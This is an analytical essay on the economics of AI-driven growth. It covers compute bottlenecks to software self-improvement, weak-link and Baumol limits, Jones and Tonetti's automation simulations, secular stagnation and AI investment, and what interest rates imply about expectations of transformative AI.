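AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes four possible shortages: human labour for tasks AI can't yet do, computing power for experiments, computing power to run AI researchers, and computing power to train the next model. Better software may do little to speed up progress if any of these shortages is severe.

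Ho and Whitfill estimate how much a shortage of experiments would matter. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the input to software research, and AI can expand only the other third, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total research effort by just 26%. Their condition for software progress to speed up then changes from r > 1 to r ÷ 3 > 1. Dividing their estimates of r, 1.3 and 1.9, by three gives about 0.4 and 0.6, so software progress would slow down.

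Even this assumes that more thought can always partly make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, the speed of progress has a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a case where the elasticity of substitution between the two is about 0.83. Unlimited superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times faster. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, the limit would be 2 times faster.

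A ceiling of 30 would rule out an explosion in the strict sense, but a year's progress would still take only about twelve days at first. A ceiling of 2 would be barely noticeable by comparison, so the elasticity matters a lot.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When the paper counts all the computing power used for research, the elasticity of substitution between the two is about 2.6, so labour could easily replace computing power. The elasticity falls to about zero when the paper instead counts how many experiments the companies could run at the scale of the largest current models, which means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

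The difference arises because leading models have grown enormously. A company with ten times as much computing power can't run any more full-sized experiments if its models also need ten times as much to train. The right measure depends on how much researchers can learn from small models, and data from four companies over a decade aren't enough to determine that.

The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming an absolute limit, which would be unlikely if the elasticity of substitution between them were very low. This argument is weaker if progress depends on full-sized experiments, because their number has changed much less. Forethought adds that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them each year. This helps only if researchers keep their experiments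 the same size, and in the past they have usually used the savings to train larger models.

The objection is also weaker once the number and quality of chips can grow. Suppose software's returns are 1, AI does all the thinking in software research, and experiments make up two thirds of the input. A 1% improvement in software then adds only a third of a per cent to software research. But 1% better chips, or 1% more spending on chips, still adds a full 1%, because chips supply both the experiments and the researchers. Software ends up growing 1.5 times as fast as chip quality and spending combined. If AI does a fraction f of the work in each of the other three fields, growth explodes when

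2.5 × 6.53 × f > 1

or when f is above about 6%. Without the need for experiments, any positive amount would have been enough. So a shortage of computing power could plausibly prevent an explosion based on software alone, and it would put the simulation's 5% slightly below the threshold. In an economy where AI also does a modest share of other work, it makes much less difference.

### Efficiency and capability

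*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to treating software progress as a single quantity. The standard equation implies that enough first-year students could replace any brilliant researcher. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks.

Making AI more efficient can't replace widening the range of tasks it can do, or vice versa. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's central assumption. Even with unlimited efficiency, total research could then rise only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. But AI that can do every task is of little use if the available chips can run only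 a few copies. If those copies supply as much labour as the human staff, research at most doubles.

With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, an explosion requires two kinds of returns to be above 1. The first is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of 0.92 a year and uses staff growth at leading AI companies, about 0.86 a year, as the growth rate of research effort. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

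The second measures how quickly tasks that only people can do are disappearing. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli starts from the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The evaluation group METR found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, well above 1.

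This last estimate is less secure than it looks because it depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks, which Tadepalli infers from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task over one hour would cut the capability returns to about 1.4, which is still enough.

Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Three of Tadepalli's four sources estimate its growth at between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, but the fourth estimates 0.09. That study found that AI training became roughly 7,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the model. It is unclear how much of this progress would have happened if companies couldn't build larger models, which is the situation a software-only explosion assumes. If the lowest figure is right, the efficiency returns are about 0.1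 and such an explosion could not happen.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible values, and 49% of the simulations produced an explosion. Efficiency was high enough in 56% and capability in 85%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too poor and mostly describe the past.

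Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so the shortage of computing power to run them would lower the odds of an explosion further. But the model also holds the number of chips fixed and counts AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as a gain in efficiency. People always do some share of the research in this model, however small, so an explosion happens only if that share keeps shrinking fast enough.

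## How far tasks that still need people hold growth down

People limit the pace of AI research as long as they have to do part of it, and the same may be true of the whole economy. An AI system that proves theorems doesn't change bandages or rewire old houses. Economists call such tasks weak links. Production can't do without them, so the slowest one limits total output.

The idea owes something to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold had made a few rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993. Conversable Economist compares it to a car in which some parts could withstand 300 miles an hour but the other parts limit the top speed.

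### The arithmetic of weak links

Suppose output Y depends equally on two tasks, and X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each that get done:

Y = (½ · X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task replaces the other. If σ is 0.5, the exponents all become −1, and the formula simplifies to

1/Y = ½ ÷ X₁ + ½ ÷ X₂

When both tasks start at 1, output is also 1. Doing ten times as much of the first task raises output to 1.82, and doing a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. With an unlimited amount of the first task, the first term vanishes and output is 2, the same as if both tasks had doubled.

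If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks, is 0.3, output can rise at most 1.35-fold, however much the first task increases. If σ is 1, there is no limit, and a tenfold increase in the first task raises output 3.2-fold. The 46% threshold for explosive growth assumes a σ of 1, so it ignores the limit that weak links put on output.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses computers to show how tasks that still need people limit productivity. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

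### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol used similar reasoning, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s to explain why growth might slow. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' wages still have to keep up with wages elsewhere, or musicians would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts, schooling and nursing, a growing share of spending and work moves to services whose productivity rises slowly.

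Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide services. Productivity rises 4% a year in goods and not at all in services, and households always buy the two in the same proportions. Output per worker grows by 2% a year at first. After 35 years, only a fifth of workers make goods and growth is 0.8%. After 70 years, growth is 0.2%, although productivity in goods still rises 4% a year.

Growth would therefore slow even if ideas weren't getting harder to find in any industry, and part of that slowdown would appear as a higher β for the whole economy in Bloom and colleagues' method. But the shift in spending towards services can't explain their results for chips or seeds. It also explains the timing of the American slowdown poorly, because spending shifts gradually, whereas productivity growth dropped abruptly and later revived for about a decade.

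Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of American business income going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. The share fell because computer prices dropped faster than computer use spread. When a technology's share of income shrinks as it improves, further improvement adds less to total output.

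### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti ask how much richer the economy would be if some of its tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ = 0.5, 1/Y is a sum with one term for each task, and each term is proportional to what the economy spends on that task. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software removes about 2% of the sum. This multiplies output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%.

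The table gives output as a multiple of today's.

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third of GDP | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of GDP | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of GDP | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The second row represents AI that does all work a person could do remotely with a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that share pays for such work. With their preferred σ of 0.3, an unlimited supply of this work raises GDP by 19% (they round it to 18%).

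That is a small gain from unlimited thought, but the calculation assumes the replaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, twice as many people would be doing that work. By the same formula, output would rise by about 48%. The calculation also leaves out new investment and any inventions the AI makes.

The choice of σ matters more as the share of automated work increases. Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for setting σ at 0.3. First, computers' share of income has fallen, as expected if σ is below 1. Second, studies have measured how easily firms substitute machines for workers. The average estimate in a review of these studies is 0.3, and two more recent studies find 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These studies should overstate σ, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, whereas σ applies to a fixed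 division of tasks between people and machines.

Both reasons support a value below 1, but not 0.3 in particular. The computer share would also fall if σ were 0.6. The studies look at ordinary changes in wages and equipment, which are far smaller than a jump to an infinite supply of anything. Jones seems to have since moved to a lower value. Conversable Economist, citing the published version of his essay, reports that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19%, which matches a σ of 0.2.

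Forecasts for the next decade are smaller still. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 paper in which Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over a decade, AI would raise productivity by less than 1% on Acemoglu's estimate and by about 7% on theirs. American TFP growth fell by 1.3 points after 2003, so AI would undo about half of that slowdown on the higher estimate and hardly any of it on the lower one.

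### Past automation, according to ChatGPT

To forecast beyond one-time gains, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. In their model, firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. At the moment a firm switches, the two cost the same, so the firm gains nothing from the switch itself. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

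TFP growth therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers how fast people get better at their tasks, plus all other sources of productivity. For American business between 1950 and 2023, it comes to about −0.1% a year. Machines improved 3.6 points a year faster than people, and capital's share averaged 0.35, so productivity growth was −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. The figures exclude gains from education, which helps explain why people improved so little. Jones and Tonetti guess that today's graduate would not be much better than one from 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

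They also calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become almost free, so further improvement in them would have added little, and the tasks people still did would have limited growth.

This requires knowing which tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistical office records. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how much of each task machines did in various years. For American business, the estimated average automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and slightly less after 2000.

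By this count, people now do a fifth of the tasks but earn 58% of the income, as one would expect if the tasks that still need people are the scarce ones.

The results depend heavily on a language model's guess about 1950, which is weak evidence. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called it the key "weak link" in their own work. If machines took over tasks half as fast as the guess implies, they may have improved as little as 0.1 points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. The claim that automation drove most growth would then lose its support.

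### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti next run the model forward. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research. Output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more research.

In the March 2026 version, one simulation assumes that AI continues the historical pattern, while the other assumes that machines everywhere start to improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

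| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy improves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Explosion | Not this century | Shortly before 2060 |

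Newer figures are a little faster. In Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the computing scenario, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere".

The computing scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, but actual growth didn't reach that rate. If AI causes such a break, it makes more sense to count the roughly 40 years to an explosion from the start of the break than to treat 2060 as a forecast.

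Jones and Tonetti also consider three cases for the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. Nearly all income then goes to workers, because everything machines do has become almost free. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If AI follows past patterns, growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years, so whether some tasks, such as teaching kindergarten, will always need people hardly affects growth this century.

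Growth accelerates in both simulations even though ideas get much harder to find, with β set to 3. This happens because the model has to reproduce the automation that actually took place. If ideas are very hard to find, there must have been few of them, so each one must have improved machines a lot. In the first simulation, 1% more ideas makes machines 4.1% more productive. Growth in that simulation speeds up slowly, taking more than a century to get close to its long-run rate of 19% a year.

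### How fast automation has to spread

Davidson and colleagues find that weak links don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. The equations in Jones and Tonetti's paper help show why.

Suppose machines take over half of the tasks that people still do. The same workers can then concentrate on the other half, with twice as many people on each task. If tasks were needed in fixed proportions, output could double. With a σ of 0.3 it could rise 2.7-fold, since plentiful machine work makes up for a little of what people can't do. More generally, as long as machines keep up on the tasks they already have,

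growth of output per person = improvement of people + x ÷ (1 − σ)

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year.

Growth explodes if better ideas raise output by more than enough to support the extra research that the next ideas require. With β = 3 and λ = 1, each 1% of new ideas means that further ideas require 3% more research, so it must raise output by more than 3%. In the model, people's own improvement contributes 0.5%, which leaves more than 2.5% to come from automation. Multiplying by 1 − σ, or 0.7, gives the condition that machines must take over more than 1.75% of the tasks people still do for each 1% of new ideas.

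In the first simulation, ideas grow by 1% a year and machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. This is just short of the rate needed for an explosion, so growth rises to a high rate without exploding. In the computing simulation, machines take over about 4% of the remaining tasks each year, more than double the rate needed. If ChatGPT overestimated past automation twofold, the first simulation would fall far short, and long-run growth would be only about 1.3% a year by the same arithmetic.

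The value of σ matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the required 1.75% to 2%, and even completely fixed proportions of tasks would raise it only to 2.5%. Weak links severely limit growth when automation stops at a certain point, as in the calculation with unlimited software, but if automation keeps spreading, people keep moving to the remaining tasks and the limit keeps rising.

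If people always have to do even a small share of tasks, growth cannot explode in the strict sense, but output could still rise a great deal. With σ at 0.3, if the human share fell from 19% of tasks to 3% and stayed there, output per person could increase about 14-fold before the remaining tasks stopped it. At 10% growth a year, that would take almost 30 years.

### Whether AI will spread like earlier machines

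The disagreement about growth is then mostly about x, the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks. Machines have taken over 1.7% of those tasks a year, which halves the human share every 41 years. For output per person to grow by 30% a year, they would have to take over about 21% a year, which would halve the human share every three or four years.

Jones expects the change to be gradual because earlier ones were. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to transform the economy. The American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless cars in 2005, and such cars are still spreading more than 20 years later. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

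He also mentions a gloomier possibility, that the great inventions of the past century and a half kept growth from slowing, and that AI will only do the same for a while longer. This fits the evidence that research is getting harder. But he doesn't expect this outcome, and thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

A blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor thinks even the computing scenario is too slow, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger argues that earlier machines each did one job, while what AI systems now learn carries over from one task to another. Most of Jones and Tonetti's industry data end in 2017 and could hardly show this. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably still do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class or negotiating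 a delicate deal. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

That forecast depends on robots that can do ordinary physical work as well as a typical person by about the end of the decade. Bayesian Investor says this probably accounts for nearly all of the disagreement with Jones. The evidence offered is mainly METR's measurements of rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, along with two demonstrations of dexterous robots. METR's tasks are done on a computer, so they are good evidence about cognitive work but rather poor evidence about nursing or wiring. The history of driverless cars suggests that going from impressive demonstrations to ordinary use can take decades. Still, the criticism of the data seems right, because a rate of automation from before language models is a weak guide to how they will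 affect office work.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for assuming that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, when firms would aim their research at whichever tasks were limiting their output. Firms have always had a reason to do this, so the historical rate must already include some of this targeting. But the incentive grows as human tasks become fewer and take a larger share of spending, and the model leaves this out.

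Coey also points out that AI in the model can improve itself only by raising output, which pays for more research of every kind. In reality, an AI company can use a better system to improve the next one long before GDP rises. Leaving this out could make the simulated acceleration much too slow, particularly if returns to software research are around 1 or higher.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. This would change the model less than it seems to, because the model already lets machines replace people at any task once the machines are cheap enough. The result depends on how soon that happens. Coey's doubt about treating people and machines as separate within each task may matter more. AI might make a nurse better at nursing as well as reduce the time she spends on paperwork. If AI made people 3% more productive each year at the tasks they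 kept, growth could continue at 3% even if those tasks never went away.

Coey admits that proposing extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them, and he doesn't estimate how much any of them would add to growth.

If machines eventually took over all the human work that growth needs, other weak links would remain. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one, and Conversable Economist mentions land, natural resources, and the time organisations and governments take to change. The formula applies to power stations as well as nurses, but machines can build more power stations, whereas better technology no longer leads to more people.

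## Secular stagnation as a shortage of demand

In its strict sense, the theory of secular stagnation is about a lasting shortage of spending, whereas scarce ideas and weak links limit how much an economy can produce.

### Hansen's forecast

Alvin Hansen gave the theory its best-known statement in a December 1938 address to American economists, published as Hansen (1939), *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*. American output fell by more than 25% between 1929 and 1933 and then grew strongly until 1937, according to *Alvin Hansen's secular stagnation* (2016), but in 1938 the country was back in recession. Conversable Economist's *Secular Stagnation* (2013) quotes Hansen's description of "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and leave behind unemployment that never goes away.

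When households save part of their income, firms can sell everything they make only if someone else spends that money. Usually this is a company that borrows it to build a factory or buy machines. If companies want to invest less than households want to save, goods go unsold and workers lose their jobs. Backhouse and Boianovsky, in *Secular stagnation*, give Hansen's three reasons for expecting investment to stay weak. Settlers had reached the end of the frontier, the population was growing more slowly, and too few new inventions needed a lot of capital.

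The forecast was wrong. Military spending ended mass unemployment during the Second World War, and the depression didn't return afterwards. Population growth rose from about 0.7% a year in the 1930s to 1.7% in the 1950s, and the new families needed houses, cars and schools. Economists used the term "secular stagnation" increasingly often until 1950, then gradually dropped it.

Hansen's mechanism may still have been right, since he assumed population growth would stay low and it didn't. The government also spent far more after the war than before it. But his mistake is a good reason to be careful about forecasting decades of slow growth from one bad decade.

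### Summers's revival

Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, revived the idea of secular stagnation in a speech at the International Monetary Fund on 8 November 2013 (Backhouse and Boianovsky, 2015). He noted that even a housing bubble and easy credit had not overheated the American economy before the 2008 crisis, and that interest rates near zero had not brought a full recovery afterwards.

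Suppose, for example, that households want to save 20% of national income whatever the interest rate. Firms want to invest 18% if the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) is zero, and one percentage point more for each point that it falls. Saving and investment then balance at a real rate of −2%.

But a central bank can't push ordinary interest rates much below zero, because people would hold cash instead. If inflation is 1%, the lowest possible real rate is about −1%, and firms invest only 19%. Output then has to fall until people are poor enough to save less.

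The natural or neutral rate is the real interest rate that balances saving and investment at full employment. Boianovsky (2015) reports in *A brief history of secular stagnation* that Summers saw a strong possibility that this rate had become negative. In an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014), Summers suggested that ordinary interest-rate policy might no longer be able to deliver full employment, satisfactory growth and financial stability together.

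### A shortage of demand is not a shortage of ideas

This argument doesn't depend on how hard ideas are to find. Hansen's point about inventions comes closest to doing so, but he was concerned with how much capital they needed. Railways needed track, stations and steel mills, whereas a method that doubles the output of existing machines might be just as clever and need almost no investment. An economy could therefore find ideas easily and still be short of demand, particularly if the ideas let firms manage with less equipment.

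Economists confuse the two claims partly because both sides have used the same name. Allgoewer (2016) lists two papers on secular stagnation from the same 2015 issue of the *American Economic Review*, Robert Gordon's on a "supply-side view" and Summers's on the demand side. According to Slow Boring's *Larry Summers isn’t worried about secular stagnation anymore*, Summers later argued that Gordon's explanation, falling productivity growth, didn't fit the data. Inflation was low for most of the 2010s, which suggests weak demand more than weak capacity. But inflation was high in the 1970s, so a shortage of demand doesn't explain the productivity slowdown that began around 1973 well.

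It is therefore a mistake to cite Hansen or Summers as evidence that technology will progress slowly. But Storm's *The Secular Stagnation of Productivity Growth* explores an indirect link between weak demand and slow technological progress. A firm with idle machines has little reason to buy better ones, and a firm that expects few customers has less reason to pay for research. If unemployment keeps wages low, replacing workers with machines also saves less money. A long shortage of demand could therefore slow productivity growth, even if good ideas were plentiful.

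A shortage of demand probably explains some of the weakness after 2008, but it can't explain much of the fall in research productivity. If weak demand had slowed technology by discouraging research, research effort should have stagnated, but it kept growing by about 4% a year.

### Data centres as an outlet for saving

AI is the kind of invention that Hansen thought was missing, one that requires heavy investment. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that building data centres, power systems and chips for AI will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than in the railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

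Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts current spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. In the example above, that increase would be more than enough to close the gap between saving and investment.

The effect on American demand has been much smaller, because about three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the build-out has raised GDP by only 0.3%. The boom in AI shares, which makes their owners feel richer and spend more, brings the total to 0.6%.

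AI investment has also displaced other investment. Excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment, American private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, partly because high interest rates have reduced house building. An economy with surplus saving and idle workers could have built data centres without building fewer houses.

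In 2026, central bankers have worried mostly about too much demand. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank both raised interest rates in September. At meetings in Bangkok in October, central bankers described a worldwide competition for capital, the reverse of the surplus saving that followed 2008, according to 凤凰网's *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters reporting. Austan Goolsbee, who heads the Chicago Fed, warned in an interview that price rises caused by AI could spread to unrelated parts of the economy (Hoffman and Goswami, *AI is an inflation problem, Fed’s Goolsbee says*, 2026). Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, also said that AI investment was adding to inflation (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026).

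Summers has changed his mind too. By 2024 he had stopped worrying about secular stagnation, and in April 2026 he was worried about inflation (Smith, 2026, *Larry Summers’ new chart sounds the inflation alarm*). He told Quartz in an interview that optimism about AI was helping to offset the harm from bad economic policy. He had told Slow Boring that secular stagnation was essentially a change in the forces behind saving relative to those behind investment, whatever the cause. By that definition, a large enough rise in investment would end it.

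AI probably wasn't what ended secular stagnation, though. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that estimates of the American natural rate of interest have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Most of the rise in the paper's own estimates came between 2021 and 2023, before the surge in data-centre spending, which Furman dates from the middle of 2024.

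### AI as a cause of weak demand

AI could also bring back the shortage of demand. When Summers revived the theory, Mother Jones' *Larry Summers, Secular Stagnation, and the Great Investment Drought* (2013) listed automation among the possible causes, because machines that take over work leave people with less income to spend. It also listed rising inequality, because rich people save more of what they earn.

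Suppose AI shifts 5% of national income from workers, who save a tenth of it, to owners, who save half. Saving then rises by 2% of national income, more than the extra 1.3% of GDP now going into data centres. The investment boom may also end while the shift in income persists.

Demand would be weakest if AI replaced many workers but needed little new capital. In models of explosive growth, by contrast, owners have plenty to invest in because new machines can build more machines. A lasting shortage of demand therefore seems more likely if AI is good enough to lower wages but not to transform production.

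So far, the gains to AI's owners have increased spending through the stock market, which leaves the economy exposed if share prices fall. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, warned in November that disappointing returns on AI investment could slow the economy and raise unemployment (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). In Furman's simulation, losing both the AI build-out and the share-price gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second. Central banks now have room to cut interest rates, which they lacked in 2013.

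### Interest rates as a forecast

If investors expected AI to cause explosive growth or to kill everyone, long-term interest rates should already be high. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and would rather borrow, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save either. With less saving and more borrowing, lenders can charge more.

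The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. A risk of extinction works like a higher ρ. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, roughly what rich countries have had recently, while growth of 30% a year gives 31%.

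Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields show real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link between real rates and expected growth using forecasts from 89 countries. These results support the link, but expected growth has never been close to 30% in any of these countries.

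They noted in their original post that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year maturities were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

How much this rules out depends on how confident investors would have to be. The table applies the Ramsey figures to two bonds. In both cases, growth starts at 1% a year and may jump to 30%. The jump would come after five years for the ten-year bond and after 20 years for the thirty-year bond.

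| Chance of the jump | Real rate on the ten-year bond | Real rate on the thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| Certain | 16.5% | 11.7% |

A small chance of explosive growth hardly affects the thirty-year interest rate. Extra money is worth little to people who are already very rich, so investors value a thirty-year bond mainly for what it would pay if growth stayed ordinary, when they would need the money. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but investors could still think it has a fair chance of happening.

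### Why rates might not rise

Chow and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. If people care mostly about having more than their neighbours, growth that enriches everyone gives them no reason to save less. New products could have a similar effect by keeping extra money valuable even to the very rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

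Inequality may be a more serious problem for the argument. An abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. This can happen if AI enriches shareholders while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to become poorer. Average growth is then a poor guide to how much those people want to save.

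Other economists expect AI to raise rates for different reasons. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households that are wealthier when AI arrives control more of its labour, and competition to build that wealth could push one-year rates to 10–16% beforehand. Cowen argues more simply that AI needs a lot of investment and should make capital more productive. At the Fed, Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, while Warsh has argued that it will hold down prices and allow lower rates.

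Bond markets have so far reacted in the opposite way to what Chow and colleagues predict. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released AI models. Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest when forecasters brought forward their predictions for general AI.

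Christensen and Rudebusch found the same pattern in estimates of the natural rate. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around 26 releases, even though they rose overall. Government budget news explained only about a fifth of the overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

Under Chow and colleagues' model, the falls would mean that investors took good news about AI as a sign of slower consumption growth or a lower risk of extinction. That is possible but rather odd. Andrews and Farboodi mention other explanations, including that AI's gains go to rich households that save heavily. This is close to the view that AI deepens the shortage of demand. They can't tell which explanation is right, and neither study covers the much larger AI advances of 2026.

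### Rates in late 2026

In an interview with the Chinese business news service Yicai, Bloomberg's chief economist, Tom Orlik, said the yield on ten-year American government bonds was near 5% in early November 2026 (冯 and 高, 2026, *专访彭博全球首席经济学家*). The interviewer cited a recent report in which Bloomberg's economists raised their estimate of the natural real rate to about 2.6%. Orlik attributed the rise in rates to military borrowing and spending on AI at a time when less saving is available worldwide.

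Subtracting 2–3% for inflation leaves a real yield of 2–3% on the ten-year bond. In the simple model above, that yield is compatible with about a 10% chance of explosive growth beginning within five years, but not with a 50% chance. Heavy borrowing by governments and data-centre builders would raise rates even if nobody expected growth to change, so the yield isn't evidence for the 10% chance.

A real yield near 7% would be much stronger evidence that investors expected explosive growth, although tight monetary policy brought American rates close to that level in the early 1980s. Yields that stayed low would be harder to interpret, because investors might expect either ordinary growth or fast growth that benefits relatively few people.

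## What research output and productivity figures show so far

Research results and productivity statistics are better evidence of what AI has already changed than bond yields, which reflect what investors expect from it. By December 2026 AI had transformed output in parts of mathematics, but its effect on other research was smaller or harder to see. American productivity was growing faster than in the slow years after 2004, though most of the reasons apparently had little to do with AI.

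### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top 100 now have solutions. Thirty-two of the 100 fell in the six months before the count, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined, so the yearly rate was at least 70 times the earlier average. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem of all.

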